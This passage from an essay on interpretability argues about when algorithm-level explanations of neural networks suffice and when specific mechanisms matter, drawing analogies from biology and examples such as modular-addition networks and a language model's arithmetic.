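For many purposes, the algorithm is the right level of explanation. We can explain why a model answers "Mary" by saying that it picks the name that hasn't already appeared twice. This remains true if different heads carry out the algorithm later in training, but an explanation that cites specific heads would be out of date. The algorithmic explanation also transfers more easily between models, much as "the gonad signals to three cells" transfers between worms.

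Someone who wants to intervene on a system needs to know its particular mechanism, not just the outcome it shares with other systems. McColgan and DiFrisco cite a comparison of four proteins that control genes in the liver and have the same roles in humans and mice. Each protein binds some gene control regions in one species that it does not bind in the other, and these make up between 41 and 89 per cent of the regions it binds. One of the human binding sites is implicated in diabetes and missing in mice, so a treatment aimed at that site could not be tested on ordinary mice. Similarly, a researcher who removes a behaviour from one model by editing particular attention heads has no reason to expect the same edit to work on a model trained from different starting weights, even if both follow the same algorithm.

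The shared explanation also fails when it is broader than the evidence for it. "The network adds the numbers on a circle" is true of both the Clock and the Pizza, but it doesn't predict which pairs of numbers will make a network less confident. The same applies to a model's explanations of itself. "It added 36 and 59" describes both a pupil with pencil and paper and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only the pupil carried the one. This difference matters for predicting their mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, while a model whose rough estimate is off by 6 could get 85 or 105.
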